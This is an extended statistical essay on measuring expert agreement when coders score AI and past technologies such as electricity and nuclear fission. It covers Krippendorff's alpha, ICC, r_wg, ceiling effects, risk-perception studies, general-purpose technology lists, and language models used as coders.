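In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators gave grades from 0 to 4. Alpha was 0.571 for a single annotator's grade. The reliability of the panels' average grades was 0.802, about what the formula predicts for three annotators, so the paper bases its analyses on the panels' results.

A forecaster who uses a panel's average scores can reasonably report the higher figure, but it shows only that a similar panel would probably produce similar averages, not that the experts agree. If ten coders disagree a good deal, with a single-coder reliability of 0.3, their average would still have a reliability of 0.81. Averaging also does not reduce a mistake that all the coders share, as the example of the internet's early engineers showed.

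### How the choice of technologies changes alpha

Suppose the forecaster drops electricity and nuclear fission and keeps the printing press, recombinant DNA and cryptography. Alpha falls from 0.82 to 0.37, even though no coder has changed a score. The mean within-technology variance rises a little, from 0.43 to 0.56, but the total variance falls much further, from 2.36 to 0.88, because the broadest and narrowest technologies are gone. The coders' disagreements are now large compared with the differences between the technologies. Dropping electricity alone lowers alpha to 0.56.

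A forecaster could also raise alpha without improving the coding. Adding one obscure invention that all four coders scored 1 to the table would raise alpha from 0.82 to 0.90. Adding AI instead, for which the coders' scores vary widely, would lower it to 0.62.

Published studies have also reported negative coefficients when raters gave similar scores. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to rate 21 AI-generated research analyses on a seven-point scale. The experts' overall ratings differed by only 0.67 points on average, but the ICC was −0.15. Yao and colleagues explain that negative values can occur in small samples when the items differ little compared with the disagreement between raters. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), two annotators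 rated the coherence of written justifications. Their paired ratings were within one point of each other 92 percent of the time, but alpha was −0.04. The paper attributes this mainly to the narrow range of the ratings rather than to any serious disagreement.

The four coders separate very broad technologies from very narrow ones well, so such a low result need not worry a forecaster who only needs that distinction. The 0.37 figure is more relevant if the forecast depends on whether AI resembles the printing press more than it resembles cryptography, because coders must then be able to tell those two apart. Publishing the within-technology variances as well helps in both cases, because they don't change when someone adds or removes other rows.

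### The dispute over which coefficient to trust

Statisticians have argued for years about whether kappa and alpha correct for chance properly. Zhao, Liu and Deng analysed 22 measures of agreement in *Assumptions behind Intercoder Reliability Indices*. They and later collaborators object that the correction makes sense only if coders guess deliberately and as often as possible, whereas real coders try to answer correctly and guess only when a case is too hard.

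Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, tested the objection by having more than 300 people judge the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers had set the lengths, so they knew the right answers. They used the number of matching wrong answers to estimate how often two people had agreed by luck, subtracted this from observed agreement, and called the result true reliability. They then assembled the judgments into 384 sessions of 100 pairs, varying the difficulty, the number of categories and how unevenly the right answers were distributed.

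Percent agreement, the measure that the others were meant to improve on, predicted true reliability best, accounting for 84 percent of its variation. AC1 accounted for 72 percent, and kappa and alpha for 31 percent each. Percent agreement overestimated reliability by 13 points on average, while kappa and alpha underestimated it by more than 31. Kappa and alpha underestimated it even more when the right answers were unevenly distributed. Alpha averaged 0.37 when the right answers were split evenly and 0.05 when 99 percent fell on one side, although true reliability was about 0.55 in both conditions.

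This is good evidence that kappa and alpha don't estimate the share of agreement that is free of luck. It is less clear that they should. The experiment's standard was observed agreement minus a correction that averaged 13 points, which favored percent agreement. Krippendorff describes an alpha of 0 as the result when observers cannot distinguish among the items, so the coefficient concerns whether scores carry information about differences. Two people who give the most common answer for every bar will always agree, but their answers are useless for finding the exceptions. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators*, report that Krippendorff acknowledged that alpha doesn't measure agreement between coders. They treat this as a damaging concession, though it can also be read as a description of alpha's purpose.

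Researchers disagree about whether AC1 should replace kappa. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) reviews the debate and cites simulations by Konstantinidis and colleagues in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa in yes-or-no tasks with several coders. It also cites Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 rests on a different model from kappa and estimates a different quantity, so it isn't a corrected version of kappa.

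The experiment has limited bearing on scores like those in the invented table. Its coders judged bars that had right answers and chose between unordered categories, so it did not test the interval version of alpha or the ICC. For a scale from 1 to 7, either is better than unweighted kappa or AC1. The 2024 paper favours using two or more measures whose weaknesses do the least harm in the given situation. A forecaster could follow that advice by reporting alpha or ICC(2,1) with the share of scores within one point, and including the full table so that readers can apply another formula.

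### Thresholds and confidence intervals

Krippendorff requires an alpha of at least 0.800 and allows tentative conclusions from 0.667. In the variance formula, this means disagreement about a single technology can make up at most a fifth of the total variance at the higher threshold and a third at the lower one. These thresholds are conventions and do not follow from the mathematics. For kappa, Landis and Koch proposed calling values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". According to James, medical and psychological researchers often treat an ICC above 0.75 as strong. A result of 0.79 can therefore count as strong, substantial or tentative, depending on the coefficient and the convention.

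With five technologies, the hypothetical coders would meet Krippendorff's stricter threshold, but with three they would miss even the lenient one. James also cites Wong and colleagues, who consider fixed thresholds too rigid for complex or subjective tasks and propose benchmarks based on replication instead. A forecaster could apply this idea by having a second panel score the same technologies and checking whether the forecast changes.

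Thresholds are even harder to apply when there are few technologies, because the result depends heavily on which ones are included. A 95 percent confidence interval shows the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well. For the five technologies, the one-way form, ICC(1,1), is also 0.84, with a standard interval of about 0.55 to 0.98. If four coders scored 12 technologies and their ICC was 0.80, the interval would be about 0.61 to 0.93. With 20 technologies it would be about 0.66 to 0.90, which still extends from just below Krippendorff's lower threshold to well above the upper one.

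Estimates of agreement can be quite uncertain even with 75 cases. In *MedSkillAudit*, Hou, Lao and colleagues (2026) compared an automated audit with expert reviews of 75 software add-ons for medical AI agents. The ICC between the audit and the experts' consensus was 0.449, with an interval from 0.250 to 0.610. In one category of 15 add-ons, the ICC was −0.567, and Hou and colleagues treat results for groups of that size as descriptive only.

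Researchers can estimate an interval for alpha by bootstrapping, which the software package *krippendorffsalpha* supports. The computer draws technologies at random from the table, allowing repeats, until it has a new table of the same size. It then recalculates alpha and repeats the process many times. With only five technologies, about a third of the new tables would leave out electricity, so many of the results would fall well below 0.82.

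Recruiting more coders narrows the interval for the ICC only slightly. With 12 technologies and an ICC of 0.80, going from four coders to ten would narrow it from 0.61–0.93 to about 0.65–0.92. Adding technologies would narrow it more, but a forecaster who adds them just for that purpose may have to include cases that have little to do with AI.

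## How to measure disagreement about a single technology

Alpha and the intraclass correlation (ICC) measure how well coders distinguish the technologies in a set, so neither can measure how much coders disagree about AI alone. Alpha compares disagreement about the same technology with disagreement across the whole table. If AI is the only row, both come from the same four scores, and alpha is 1 − 3.33/3.33, or 0. Any other four scores would also give 0, unless all four were identical, which would make the fraction 0/0 and leave alpha undefined. The ICC has the same problem. *krippendorffsalpha* explains that the interval version of alpha is the ICC of a model in which each score is the sum of an overall average, a deviation for the technology, and an error. The ICC therefore depends on how much technologies deviate from one another, which can't be estimated from a single technology.

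James, Demaree and Wolf (1983), in *Estimating Within-Group Interrater Reliability With and Without Response Bias*, wanted to measure agreement about a single manuscript, manager or team. In their simulated data, ten judges clearly agree about a single target on six similar questions, but the intraclass correlations (ICCs) are low because the questions have almost equal average ratings.

### Variance and distance between coders

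The simplest measure of disagreement about one technology is its within-technology variance. AI's is 3.33, which is 7.7 times the average of 0.43 for the five past technologies. Variance squares each coder's distance from the average score, so Coders 1 and 4, each two points away, account for four fifths of AI's variance.

The mean absolute difference between pairs of coders is easier to interpret. Two coders differ on average by 2.33 points on AI and by 0.73 points on a past technology, a ratio of 3.2. A forecaster could describe the same AI scores as nearly eight times or about three times as scattered, so the ratio should always be reported with its unit. The mean absolute difference is best used only as a description, since *krippendorffsalpha* warns that using absolute instead of squared differences makes alpha much too low.

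| Technology | Average | Variance | Mean absolute difference | r_wg | Alpha if omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 6.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| Nuclear fission | 2.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Printing press | 5.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Recombinant DNA | 3.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.61 |
| Cryptography | 4.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| AI | 5.00 | 3.33 | 2.33 | 0.17 | 0.82 |

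*An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners* (O'Neill, 2017) reviews several other measures for rating scales. One is the average distance of the scores from their mean. Burke and Dunlap proposed a limit of one sixth of the number of levels for this measure, which is 1.17 on a seven-level scale. The average distance is 1.5 for AI and no more than 0.5 for any past technology.

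O'Neill also covers the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean, which is a poor choice for attribute scores. By this measure, coders disagree less about electricity (0.07) than about fission (0.18). If the scale were reversed, so that 7 meant the narrowest use, the same opinions would give 0.40 for electricity and 0.10 for fission. Permanyer, Seth and Yalonetzky (2022), in *Inequality measurement for bounded variables*, call such reversals the consistency problem. Reversing the scale does not change the variance or the mean absolute difference.

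### The within-group agreement index

The within-group agreement index, r_wg, compares the variance of the scores with the variance that random scoring would produce:

r_wg = 1 − (observed variance / variance expected from random scoring)

James and colleagues start by assuming that a coder scoring at random is equally likely to choose any level. With A levels, the expected variance is (A² − 1)/12, which is 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. AI's r_wg is therefore 1 − 3.33/4, or 0.17, and the past technologies average 0.89. For comparison, James and colleagues get 0.13 for ten judgments spread almost evenly over a five-point scale, and 0.94 for ten clustered near the top of a seven-point scale.

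The inventors of r_wg first called it a measure of reliability, which Schmidt and Hunter criticised. Demaree, Wolf and James (1993) responded in *rwg* with a new derivation that presents it as a measure of agreement about a single target. Agreement is the better description here, because an r_wg of 0.94 for electricity doesn't show that the coders could tell electricity from anything else.

The result depends heavily on the distribution assumed for random scores. Coders who know little about a technology may avoid the ends of the scale. If they chose only among 3, 4 and 5, with equal probability, the expected variance would be 0.67. Cryptography's scores have exactly that variance, so its r_wg would fall from 0.83 to 0. James and colleagues call this problem response bias, meaning a shared habit that makes judges' scores similar even when they have no shared knowledge of the target.

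Some researchers instead compare the scores with the greatest possible disagreement, when half the coders choose 1 and half choose 7. The reference variance is then 9, and AI's index rises to 0.63, only slightly above the 0.56 that random scoring would produce. Many researchers require 0.70, a convention that O'Neill traces to what was essentially a phone call, but applying the same cutoff to different versions of the index makes little sense.

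The index can also be negative. If two coders gave AI a 7 and two gave it a 1, the variance would be 12 and r_wg would be −2. James and colleagues later recommended resetting such values to 0, but O'Neill objects that this discards information, because negative values often mean that the coders have split into two groups. A forecaster would want to know about such a split, since the average of 4 matches neither group's view.

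### Leaving one technology out

Researchers can also measure one technology's effect on reliability by calculating alpha with and without that technology. For example, adding AI to the five past technologies lowers alpha from 0.82 to 0.62.

*krippendorffsalpha* applies this method to Krippendorff's table of scores from four observers, treating the scores as unordered categories. The observers put one of the 12 items in four different categories and agree almost completely on the rest. Removing that item raises alpha from 0.74 to 0.86, which takes it above Krippendorff's stricter threshold. The 95 percent interval is 0.46 to 1.00 with the item and 0.66 to 1.00 without it, so the second interval lies within the first.

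The change in alpha from omitting a technology reflects both disagreement and how varied the scores in the table are. Omitting electricity from the six technologies lowers alpha by 0.27, while omitting AI raises it by only 0.19, so the sign of the change is essential. *sklarsomega* (2018), which describes software for a related coefficient, uses an influence statistic that gives the proportional change without its sign. By that statistic, electricity (0.43) would appear more troublesome than AI (0.31).

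Leave-one-out alpha is most useful for deciding how to report a panel's results. A forecaster who publishes only the 0.62 would imply that the coders are mediocre at scoring technologies in general, when they score the past ones well.

### How strong the evidence is

If AI were no more likely than the other five technologies to divide the coders, each of the six would have the same chance of having the largest variance, and AI would rank first one time in six. This rank test therefore gives a p-value of 17 percent, well above the conventional 5 percent threshold. It uses only the order of the variances, so the result would be the same whether AI's variance were 0.7 or 7.

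A standard test that compares the sizes of the variances gives a much stronger result. If scores followed a bell curve and all six technologies had the same true variance, a ratio of 7.7 or more would occur only about once in 400 tables. But the assumption of equal variance is doubtful, because some past technologies probably divide experts more than others do. Five past technologies are too few to show how much this varies, so although the test shows that AI's scores are more scattered than four coders' usual errors would explain, it can't show that such scatter is rare among technologies.

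The only way to strengthen the rank test is to add more past technologies. With 19, an ordinary technology in AI's place would have the largest variance one time in 20, which just reaches the 5 percent level. The past technologies also have to be fair comparisons. If the forecaster filled the list with inventions whose breadth nobody disputes, AI would easily come first, but only because of that selection.

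Scoring more attributes adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same people score all of them. If AI had the largest variance on three attributes and the three results were independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1/6 × 1/6 × 1/6, or one in 216. But if Coders 1 and 4 have different versions of AI in mind, that alone will probably make them disagree about its breadth, its speed of adoption and its dangers. In the extreme case, the three results are one result counted three times, and the probability is still one in six. A forecaster can avoid overcounting by averaging each technology's variance over all the attributes and ranking the technologies once. The extra attributes still help, because the ranking no longer depends on one badly worded question.

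The multi-question version of r_wg is unsuitable for this purpose because it assumes that all the questions measure the same thing. It also rises as questions are added. If AI's variance were 3.33 on every attribute, the index for AI would be 0.17 with one attribute, 0.50 with five and 0.67 with ten, even though the coders disagreed just as much each time.

More coders make each variance estimate more precise. With four coders and normally distributed scores, the 95 percent interval for AI's true variance starts at about 1.1 and extends beyond the largest value the scale allows. With 20 coders and the same observed variance, it would run from about 1.9 to 7.1. The forecaster could then be fairly sure that experts disagree more about AI than about the other five technologies. But even with a thousand coders, the comparison would still cover only six technologies. A second panel would have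 the same limitation, although it would show whether the wide spread in AI's scores depended on who was on the first panel.

### The ceiling effect

Electricity has one of the smallest variances in the table, but this is weak evidence of agreement, because its average is so close to the top of the scale. A technology's average limits the population variance, which divides the squared deviations by the number of coders instead of one less:

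largest population variance = (mean − 1) × (7 − mean)

The largest possible variance is 9 at a mean of 4 but only 1.44 at a mean of 6.75. Reaching 1.44 would take 23 coders who chose 7 and one who chose 1. *Sidelining the mean* (Mestdagh, 2017) derives the exact limit for any number of scores. For four scores with a mean of 6.75, the limit is a sample variance of 0.25, which is electricity's variance. Four whole-number scores can average 6.75 only if three are 7 and one is 6, so a reader who knows the mean can already work out the variance.

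The same effect occurs at the bottom of the scale, and it also distorts r_wg. O'Neill cites a study by Brown and Hauenstein in which average ratings correlated at 0.63 with the multi-question version of r_wg. A panel could therefore seem to agree more about very broad and very narrow technologies because their ratings fall near the ends of the scale. A forecaster who compares AI, rated somewhere in the middle, with famous successes rated near the top would find more disagreement about AI even if the experts' underlying opinions varied just as much for both.

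Brown and Hauenstein proposed an index, a_wg, that compares the observed variance with the largest variance possible at the same average. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when the variance is half the maximum and −1 when the variance is at the maximum. AI gets 0.38 and the printing press 0.88, but these figures are only illustrations because the index needs at least six coders on a seven-level scale. With four coders, it also can't be interpreted for averages below 2.5 or above 5.5, so it can't be used for electricity.

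Mestdagh instead divides the standard deviation by its largest possible value for the given mean. This gives 0.65 for AI, 0.29 for the printing press and 1.00, the maximum, for electricity. Only one set of scores could produce electricity's mean, so the 1.00 is not evidence that the coders disagreed strongly.

Comparing technologies with similar averages avoids most of this problem. AI and the printing press both average 5.00, so the ceiling on scores limits disagreement equally for both and doesn't explain why AI's variance is five times as large. The difference could still be due to chance. With four coders per technology, AI's variance would be at least five times as large about one time in nine if the true variances were equal and the scores were normally distributed.

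The ceiling also affects the rank test. Electricity's average makes a large variance impossible, so it could not realistically have ranked first. AI's chance of ranking first among the remaining five was therefore closer to one in five than one in six.

### Models with a separate spread for each technology

Statistical models can estimate each technology's average score and how widely experts' scores vary around it. *Assessing inter-rater reliability with heterogeneous variance components models* (Martinková, Bartoš and Brabec, 2022) describes models in which the size of the error can depend on characteristics of what the raters are judging. In a comparison of technologies, the characteristic could be whether the technology is AI, or how long ago it was invented.

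Martinková and colleagues applied the model to reviewers' scores for grant proposals at the US National Institutes of Health. Reviewers disagreed more about less experienced applicants, whose scores had an error standard deviation of about 0.97, against 0.76 for experienced ones. Reliability was lower for the less experienced group when the model allowed the two groups to have different averages and higher when it didn't, but the error variance was larger for that group both times. They therefore suggest that the difference in error variance may be of more interest than the difference in reliability. This supports comparing AI's within-technology variance with that of other technologies instead of comparing two alphas.

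Their simulations show how much data this takes. One group had 1.5 times the error variance of the other, and each item had three ratings. The analysis favored a difference only 40 percent of the time with 25 items in each group, and 97 percent of the time with 200. The ratio in the invented table is much larger, but one of its two groups has only one item, AI.

This model treats scores as ordinary numbers, so it doesn't correct for the ceiling. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend an ordered-probit model for ratings. It assumes that each coder has an opinion on an unbounded continuous scale, and that thresholds convert opinions into scores. Every opinion above the top threshold becomes a 7. Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial and software for such models, and *Which movie is rated better* (2017) applies one to film ratings, with a separate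 spread of opinion for each film.

Suppose a coder gives a 7 whenever their opinion is above 6.5, and a 6 when it is between 5.5 and 6.5. About three quarters of coders will give electricity a 7 if their opinions centre on 6.84 with a standard deviation of 0.5, or on 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Four coders would produce three 7s and a 6 about 42 percent of the time in the first case and 27 percent in the second. Those scores are therefore only weak evidence for narrow agreement over a spread three times as wide. An ordered-probit model would give electricity a wide range of plausible spreads instead of treating the coders as near-unanimous, though it can't recover the hidden opinions.

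The textbook chapter *Ordinal Predicted Variable* notes that such models can also share information between technologies. With few coders, the model moves each technology's estimated spread towards the typical one, because an extreme estimate from four scores is probably partly due to chance. If it gave the typical variance of 0.43 as much weight as AI's own scores, its estimate of AI's variance would fall from 3.33 to about 1.9, still more than four times the typical value.

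With so few scores, the strength of this pull depends largely on what the forecaster assumes beforehand about how much spreads differ. In their main analysis, Martinková and colleagues assume that one group's standard deviation is unlikely to be more than about 2.7 times the other's. The observed ratio between AI and the past technologies is 2.8, so this assumption would pull AI's estimate down. Martinková and colleagues repeated their analysis of the grant scores with narrower and wider assumptions and still found a clear difference between experienced and less experienced applicants. A forecaster with four coders and six technologies should run the same check, and the answer may well change.

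## How well experts agree about past technologies

A forecaster who finds that experts disagree about AI still needs to know how much they usually disagree about technologies. The variance for past technologies averaged 0.43 in the invented table, but few researchers have published real figures to replace it. The most useful real figures come from risk psychology, where researchers have collected ratings of many technologies on fixed scales since the 1970s.

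### Ratings of 30 activities and technologies

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, electric power and nuclear power. The raters scored each item from 1 to 7 on nine characteristics of its risk, including how voluntarily people take the risk, how well scientists understand it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

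In *Rating the Risks*, the same researchers compared League members with students, business club members and a panel of 15 experts. The four groups' average ratings on the nine characteristics were quite similar. Nuclear power, for example, was at or near the extreme on all the undesirable characteristics.

The experts' judgments of overall risk differed markedly from those of lay people. Experts considered surgery, swimming and X-rays riskier than lay people did, and nuclear power and mountain climbing much less risky. The experts' average ratings followed annual deaths so closely that they seem to have equated risk with annual deaths, while lay people also gave weight to dread and to the chance that a mishap would be fatal. Much of the gap was therefore probably because the two groups meant different things by "risk". If so, experts should agree more about narrow attributes than about broad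 ones such as impact.

Similar group averages don't show that individual experts agree, because a divided panel can have the same average as a united one. In *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein acknowledge that averaging loses information about individuals but gives a more stable picture of the differences between technologies.

Average risk ratings can be stable across groups of raters. For *Risk Perception in Poland* (1990), Goszczynska, Tyszka and Slovic asked 140 people to rate the riskiness of 40 hazards from 0 to 100. They divided the raters into four groups by region and occupation, and the groups' average ratings correlated at 0.94 to 0.97. The groups averaged 35 people, and by the Spearman-Brown formula, groups of that size would produce such correlations even if the reliability of one person's ratings were only about 0.3 to 0.5.

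### Agreement between individual raters

Kendall's coefficient of concordance, W, measures agreement between individuals. Researchers rank the items by each person's ratings and add up the ranks that each item receives. They then divide the variance of these totals by the variance they would have if everyone had ranked the items identically. W is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

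Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online in 2013, using the same 30 items and nearly the same instructions. They analysed answers from 75 US residents after removing eight people who had clearly not read the instructions. The table shows W for both studies.

| Judgment | 1978 study | 2013 replication |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit to society | 0.77 | 0.50 |
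| Overall risk | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| How well science knows the risk | 0.30–0.35 | 0.76 |
| The other eight characteristics | Mostly 0.4–0.6 | 0.24–0.42 |

The two studies' average rankings correlated at 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit, despite being made 35 years apart. Individual rankings agreed much less. Among the 33 people who judged risk in 2013, W was 0.37, which means that pairs of rankings correlated at about 0.35 on average. Fox-Glassman and Weber attribute the lower agreement in 2013 to their more diverse sample.

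The figure of 0.76 for scientific knowledge is odd. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that advances since the 1970s have produced more consensus. But W measures agreement on how the items rank, and the average ratings on this characteristic all fell between 1.86 and 3.23, the narrowest range of the nine. People could easily agree that scientists understand all 30 risks well, but it is less clear why they would agree on which ones scientists understand best.

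Like ICC(3,1), W doesn't measure whether some people score everything higher than others do. Agreement on the scores themselves could therefore be lower than these figures suggest, which matters for a forecaster who will use the scores to calculate distances between technologies.

These values also describe lay people, so they can't serve directly as a baseline for experts. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk*, reviewed nine studies and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently from the public. They also identified methodological weaknesses in the early research. Even if the two groups judge alike overall, experts may agree with each other more or less than lay people do.

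Past technologies also differ in how much they divide people. Slovic and colleagues reanalysed ratings from 95 lay people, after adjusting for differences in how each person used the scales. People who saw more potential for catastrophe in nuclear power also tended to rate it as riskier. The researchers found no such patterns for bicycles, because opinions differed too little. A fair baseline for AI therefore needs both technologies that divide opinion, like nuclear power, and ones that don't, like bicycles.

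Agreement on scores also doesn't guarantee that similarity calculated from them will match people's direct judgments. Slovic and colleagues cite a study by Hutchinson in which people judged nuclear and non-nuclear electric power to be quite similar, perhaps because both generate electricity. In *Rating the Risks*, the two had sharply different profiles, with non-nuclear electric power much less dreaded and more familiar. A forecaster who calculates similarity from these nine characteristics would therefore rate the two as very different.

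### Lists of general-purpose technologies

Economists who classify technologies as general-purpose or not are in effect scoring breadth as yes or no. Their lists differ greatly in length. *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, by Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, quotes Cantner and Vannuccini's observation that some scholars accept only two or three since the industrial revolution: the steam engine, electrification and, more questionably, information and communication technology. Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar's earlier book lists 24 over about 10,000 years, from the domestication of plants to biotechnology.

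The long list includes everything on the short one, so the dispute is over technologies such as railways, cars, aeroplanes and mass production. Much of it may be about where to set the cutoff. Two economists could rank all technologies in the same order of generality and still produce lists of three and 24. Bekar and colleagues say generality is a matter of degree, and they prefer a long list partly because they want to study how several such technologies interact. If forecasters asked economists to rate how general each technology is, they might find more agreement than there is between the lists.

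Some of the disagreement is about how to define the attribute. Bekar and colleagues offer one definition for technologies with many uses and another for technologies that are widely used. Electricity meets both, but the printing press and the three-masted sailing ship meet only the second, because each has a single purpose that matters to much of the economy. The printing press's score on the breadth rubric depended on a similar choice.

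Other economists include a technology's effects in the definition. Jovanovic and Rousseau require a general-purpose technology to have a long-lasting impact on the whole economy. Bekar and colleagues reject this condition, giving the example of lasers, which have uses in shops, hospitals and astronomy but fitted into the existing economy without much disruption. They count lasers as general-purpose, but lasers would probably fail Jovanovic and Rousseau's definition, even though the facts are the same. Even electricity might fail a strict test of effects. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* compares manufacturers' use of electricity in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century, and reports no general boost to productivity from its spread.

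The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that "general-purpose technology" is a useful category at all. He points out that the cotton gin had one purpose but arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses and made little difference. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen fails one of their six criteria, because it has close substitutes, and that their theory allows inventions outside the category to have large effects. Field also questions whether steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to belong together. They answer that all three meet the six criteria, and that theories often group cases that differ in detail. Such a grouping may be enough for a model of economic growth, but a forecaster who wants to know which of the three AI most resembles needs the details it leaves out.

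Experts also disagree about dates. For a comparison with information technology, Jovanovic and Rousseau dated the era of electricity from 1894 to 1930. Bekar and colleagues object that electricity still makes new inventions possible, so the era will not end until well into the future. They consider it clear that the electronic computer was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and was one by 1990, but accept that people can argue about when it became one. Two coders could therefore give computers opposite scores for 1970 even if they agree about every other decade.

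These lists can't provide a reliability figure, because their compilers used different definitions and had often read one another's work. They do show that specialists can disagree even about technologies with a long record when the rules don't specify what an attribute means.

### A test of 77 disruption cases

The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued that successful companies often lose their markets to rivals with simpler, cheaper products, a process Christensen called disruptive innovation. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh asked outside experts to check 77 examples from two of Christensen's books, the second written with Michael Raynor. They published the results in MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*

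Experts answered a short set of yes-or-no questions about the period before and after each innovation. To avoid influencing the answers, the interviewers didn't mention disruption until the end. The table shows how many cases had each of the four elements of the theory.

| Element of the theory | Cases in which experts confirmed it |
|---|---|
| Established companies were steadily improving their products | 53 (69%) |
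| Their products went beyond what customers needed | 17 (22%) |
| They were capable of responding to the new rival | 47 (61%) |
| They floundered because of it | 48 (62%) |
| All four | 7 (9%) |

If Christensen and Raynor count as a coder who always answered "yes", they agreed with the experts on only 22 percent of cases for the second element. Percent agreement is more informative here than Cohen's kappa, which would be 0 for all four elements because it is always 0 when only one coder's answers vary.

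The study contains much less information about whether the experts agreed with each other. *Debating Disruptive Innovation* (Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman) describes a study with 79 experts, which Vázquez Sampere objects is too few for 77 industries. *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (King, 2017) gives the number as 82. Either way, there was about one expert for each case, although some cases had several and some experts knew more than one case. When experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the element as confirmed. This rule favoured Christensen's theory, which makes the low totals more convincing, but it also removed the disagreements that a reliability study would need to count.

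King and Baatartogtokh argue that a few random errors wouldn't change their main findings. This is reasonable for the finding about customers' needs, which 60 of the 77 cases contradicted. The count of cases with all four elements is more sensitive to such errors. If each answer had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, a case that truly had all four elements would have only a 66 percent chance of being counted.

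Some disagreement came from questions that did not suit the case. When asked whether surgery had exceeded patients' needs before keyhole techniques arrived, one medical expert wondered whether that would mean "too little risk of death". King recalls that the hardest task was defining when a company had been disrupted, and that the researchers settled on the loss of substantial market share. Experts needed such rules even though they were judging past events.

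### Shared sources

Experts may agree about the past partly because they learned it from the same books. Field criticised economists for treating the dynamo as the invention that made commercial electricity possible, because he considered the steam turbine more critical. Bekar and colleagues concede that their earlier book appears to put too much weight on the practical dynamo of 1867. Coders who had all relied on that book might well have agreed on 1867 as electricity's starting date, but because they shared a source, their agreement would hardly have been independent confirmation of the date.

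Reliability measures can't distinguish errors that all coders share from real differences between technologies. Suppose that the real differences have a variance of 2, that errors from a shared textbook have a variance of 0.5, and that each coder's own errors also have a variance of 0.5. Every coder makes the same textbook errors, so the intraclass correlation includes them with the real differences and comes to 2.5/3, or 0.83. The real differences account for only 2/3, or 0.67, of the variance.

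A forecaster could look for shared errors by recruiting coders from different fields and countries, or by giving two panels evidence from different sources. If coders agree within each panel but the two panels disagree, the difference in sources is a likely cause of the disagreement. Asking coders to record the evidence for each score would also show when ten scores depend on a single book.

### Hindsight

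Experts who score a past technology know how it turned out. Bekar and colleagues find it surprising that computers and the internet became general-purpose technologies, because their inventors often meant them for specific uses. Coders today would readily give both a high score for breadth, even if the scheme required them to judge each technology as it was when new.

The best test of expert agreement would use scores from when nuclear fission, recombinant DNA or the internet was new, but no published study appears to report how divided a panel of experts was about any of them at that stage. The closest evidence comes from lay people. In the early 1980s, Slovic and colleagues counted DNA technology among the hazards that people dreaded and considered poorly understood, but this finding describes people's average position and doesn't show how much they disagreed.

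Opinions about nuclear power varied widely in the 1970s, when the industry was still fairly young. *Rating the Risks* used people's answers to estimate how many deaths each person expected from nuclear power in a disastrous year. More than a quarter expected at least 100,000, while about 60 percent expected no more than 10,000, so many pairs of people differed at least tenfold. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 deaths soon afterward.

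Hindsight can hide past disagreement among experts. In 1995, Christensen and Joseph Bower warned that makers of computer disk drives were neglecting a new 1.8-inch format and risked losing their market to those who adopted it. Gary Marks, a vice president at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed. Christensen and Bower replied that he was making the mistake they had warned about. King and Baatartogtokh recount that Marks proved right and that manufacturers no longer make 1.8-inch drives. Experts who scored the format's prospects today would probably all give it a low score, even though specialists disagreed in 1995.

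One dispute can't show how often specialists disagreed about new technologies, and writers may remember this one because a famous theorist was wrong. But it shows why present-day agreement about electricity is a poor baseline for AI. A fairer baseline would come from judgments experts recorded when electricity was about as old as AI is now. If experts left no scores from that time, coders could score what engineers, officials and critics wrote then. The coders would still know the outcome, but they would be scoring other people's recorded opinions instead of their own.

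### Language models as coders

A forecaster could use language models to score hundreds of technologies cheaply. Some evidence exists on how well such scores match those of experts, but it comes from research assessment, not the history of technology. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 58 journal articles from one British university department. Two reviewers read each article, and a senior team then agreed on a rating. The models received official instructions for judging originality, significance and rigour. Each model scored every article 30 times, and the researchers averaged the results.

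The models' average ratings correlated moderately with the human ratings, whether the models had the full text or only the title and abstract. Langfeldt and colleagues conclude that the models were guessing the ratings instead of evaluating the research, since nobody can properly assess an article's rigour from its abstract. A model scoring electricity could likewise reproduce what people usually write about it without applying the coding scheme. The researchers ran these tests in March 2025 on GPT-4o, its smaller version and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Much stronger models have since replaced them and may follow a coding scheme more closely.

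Langfeldt and colleagues also report that earlier studies consistently found that models' scores tended to cluster in the middle and upper parts of the scale, and were typically higher than human scores. Researchers could use the scores to rank articles, but a single score meant little by itself. In a comparison of technologies, such compressed scores would make AI look similar to nearly everything. The review also mentions possible biases against older research. A similar bias about technologies would particularly distort comparisons between AI and past technologies.

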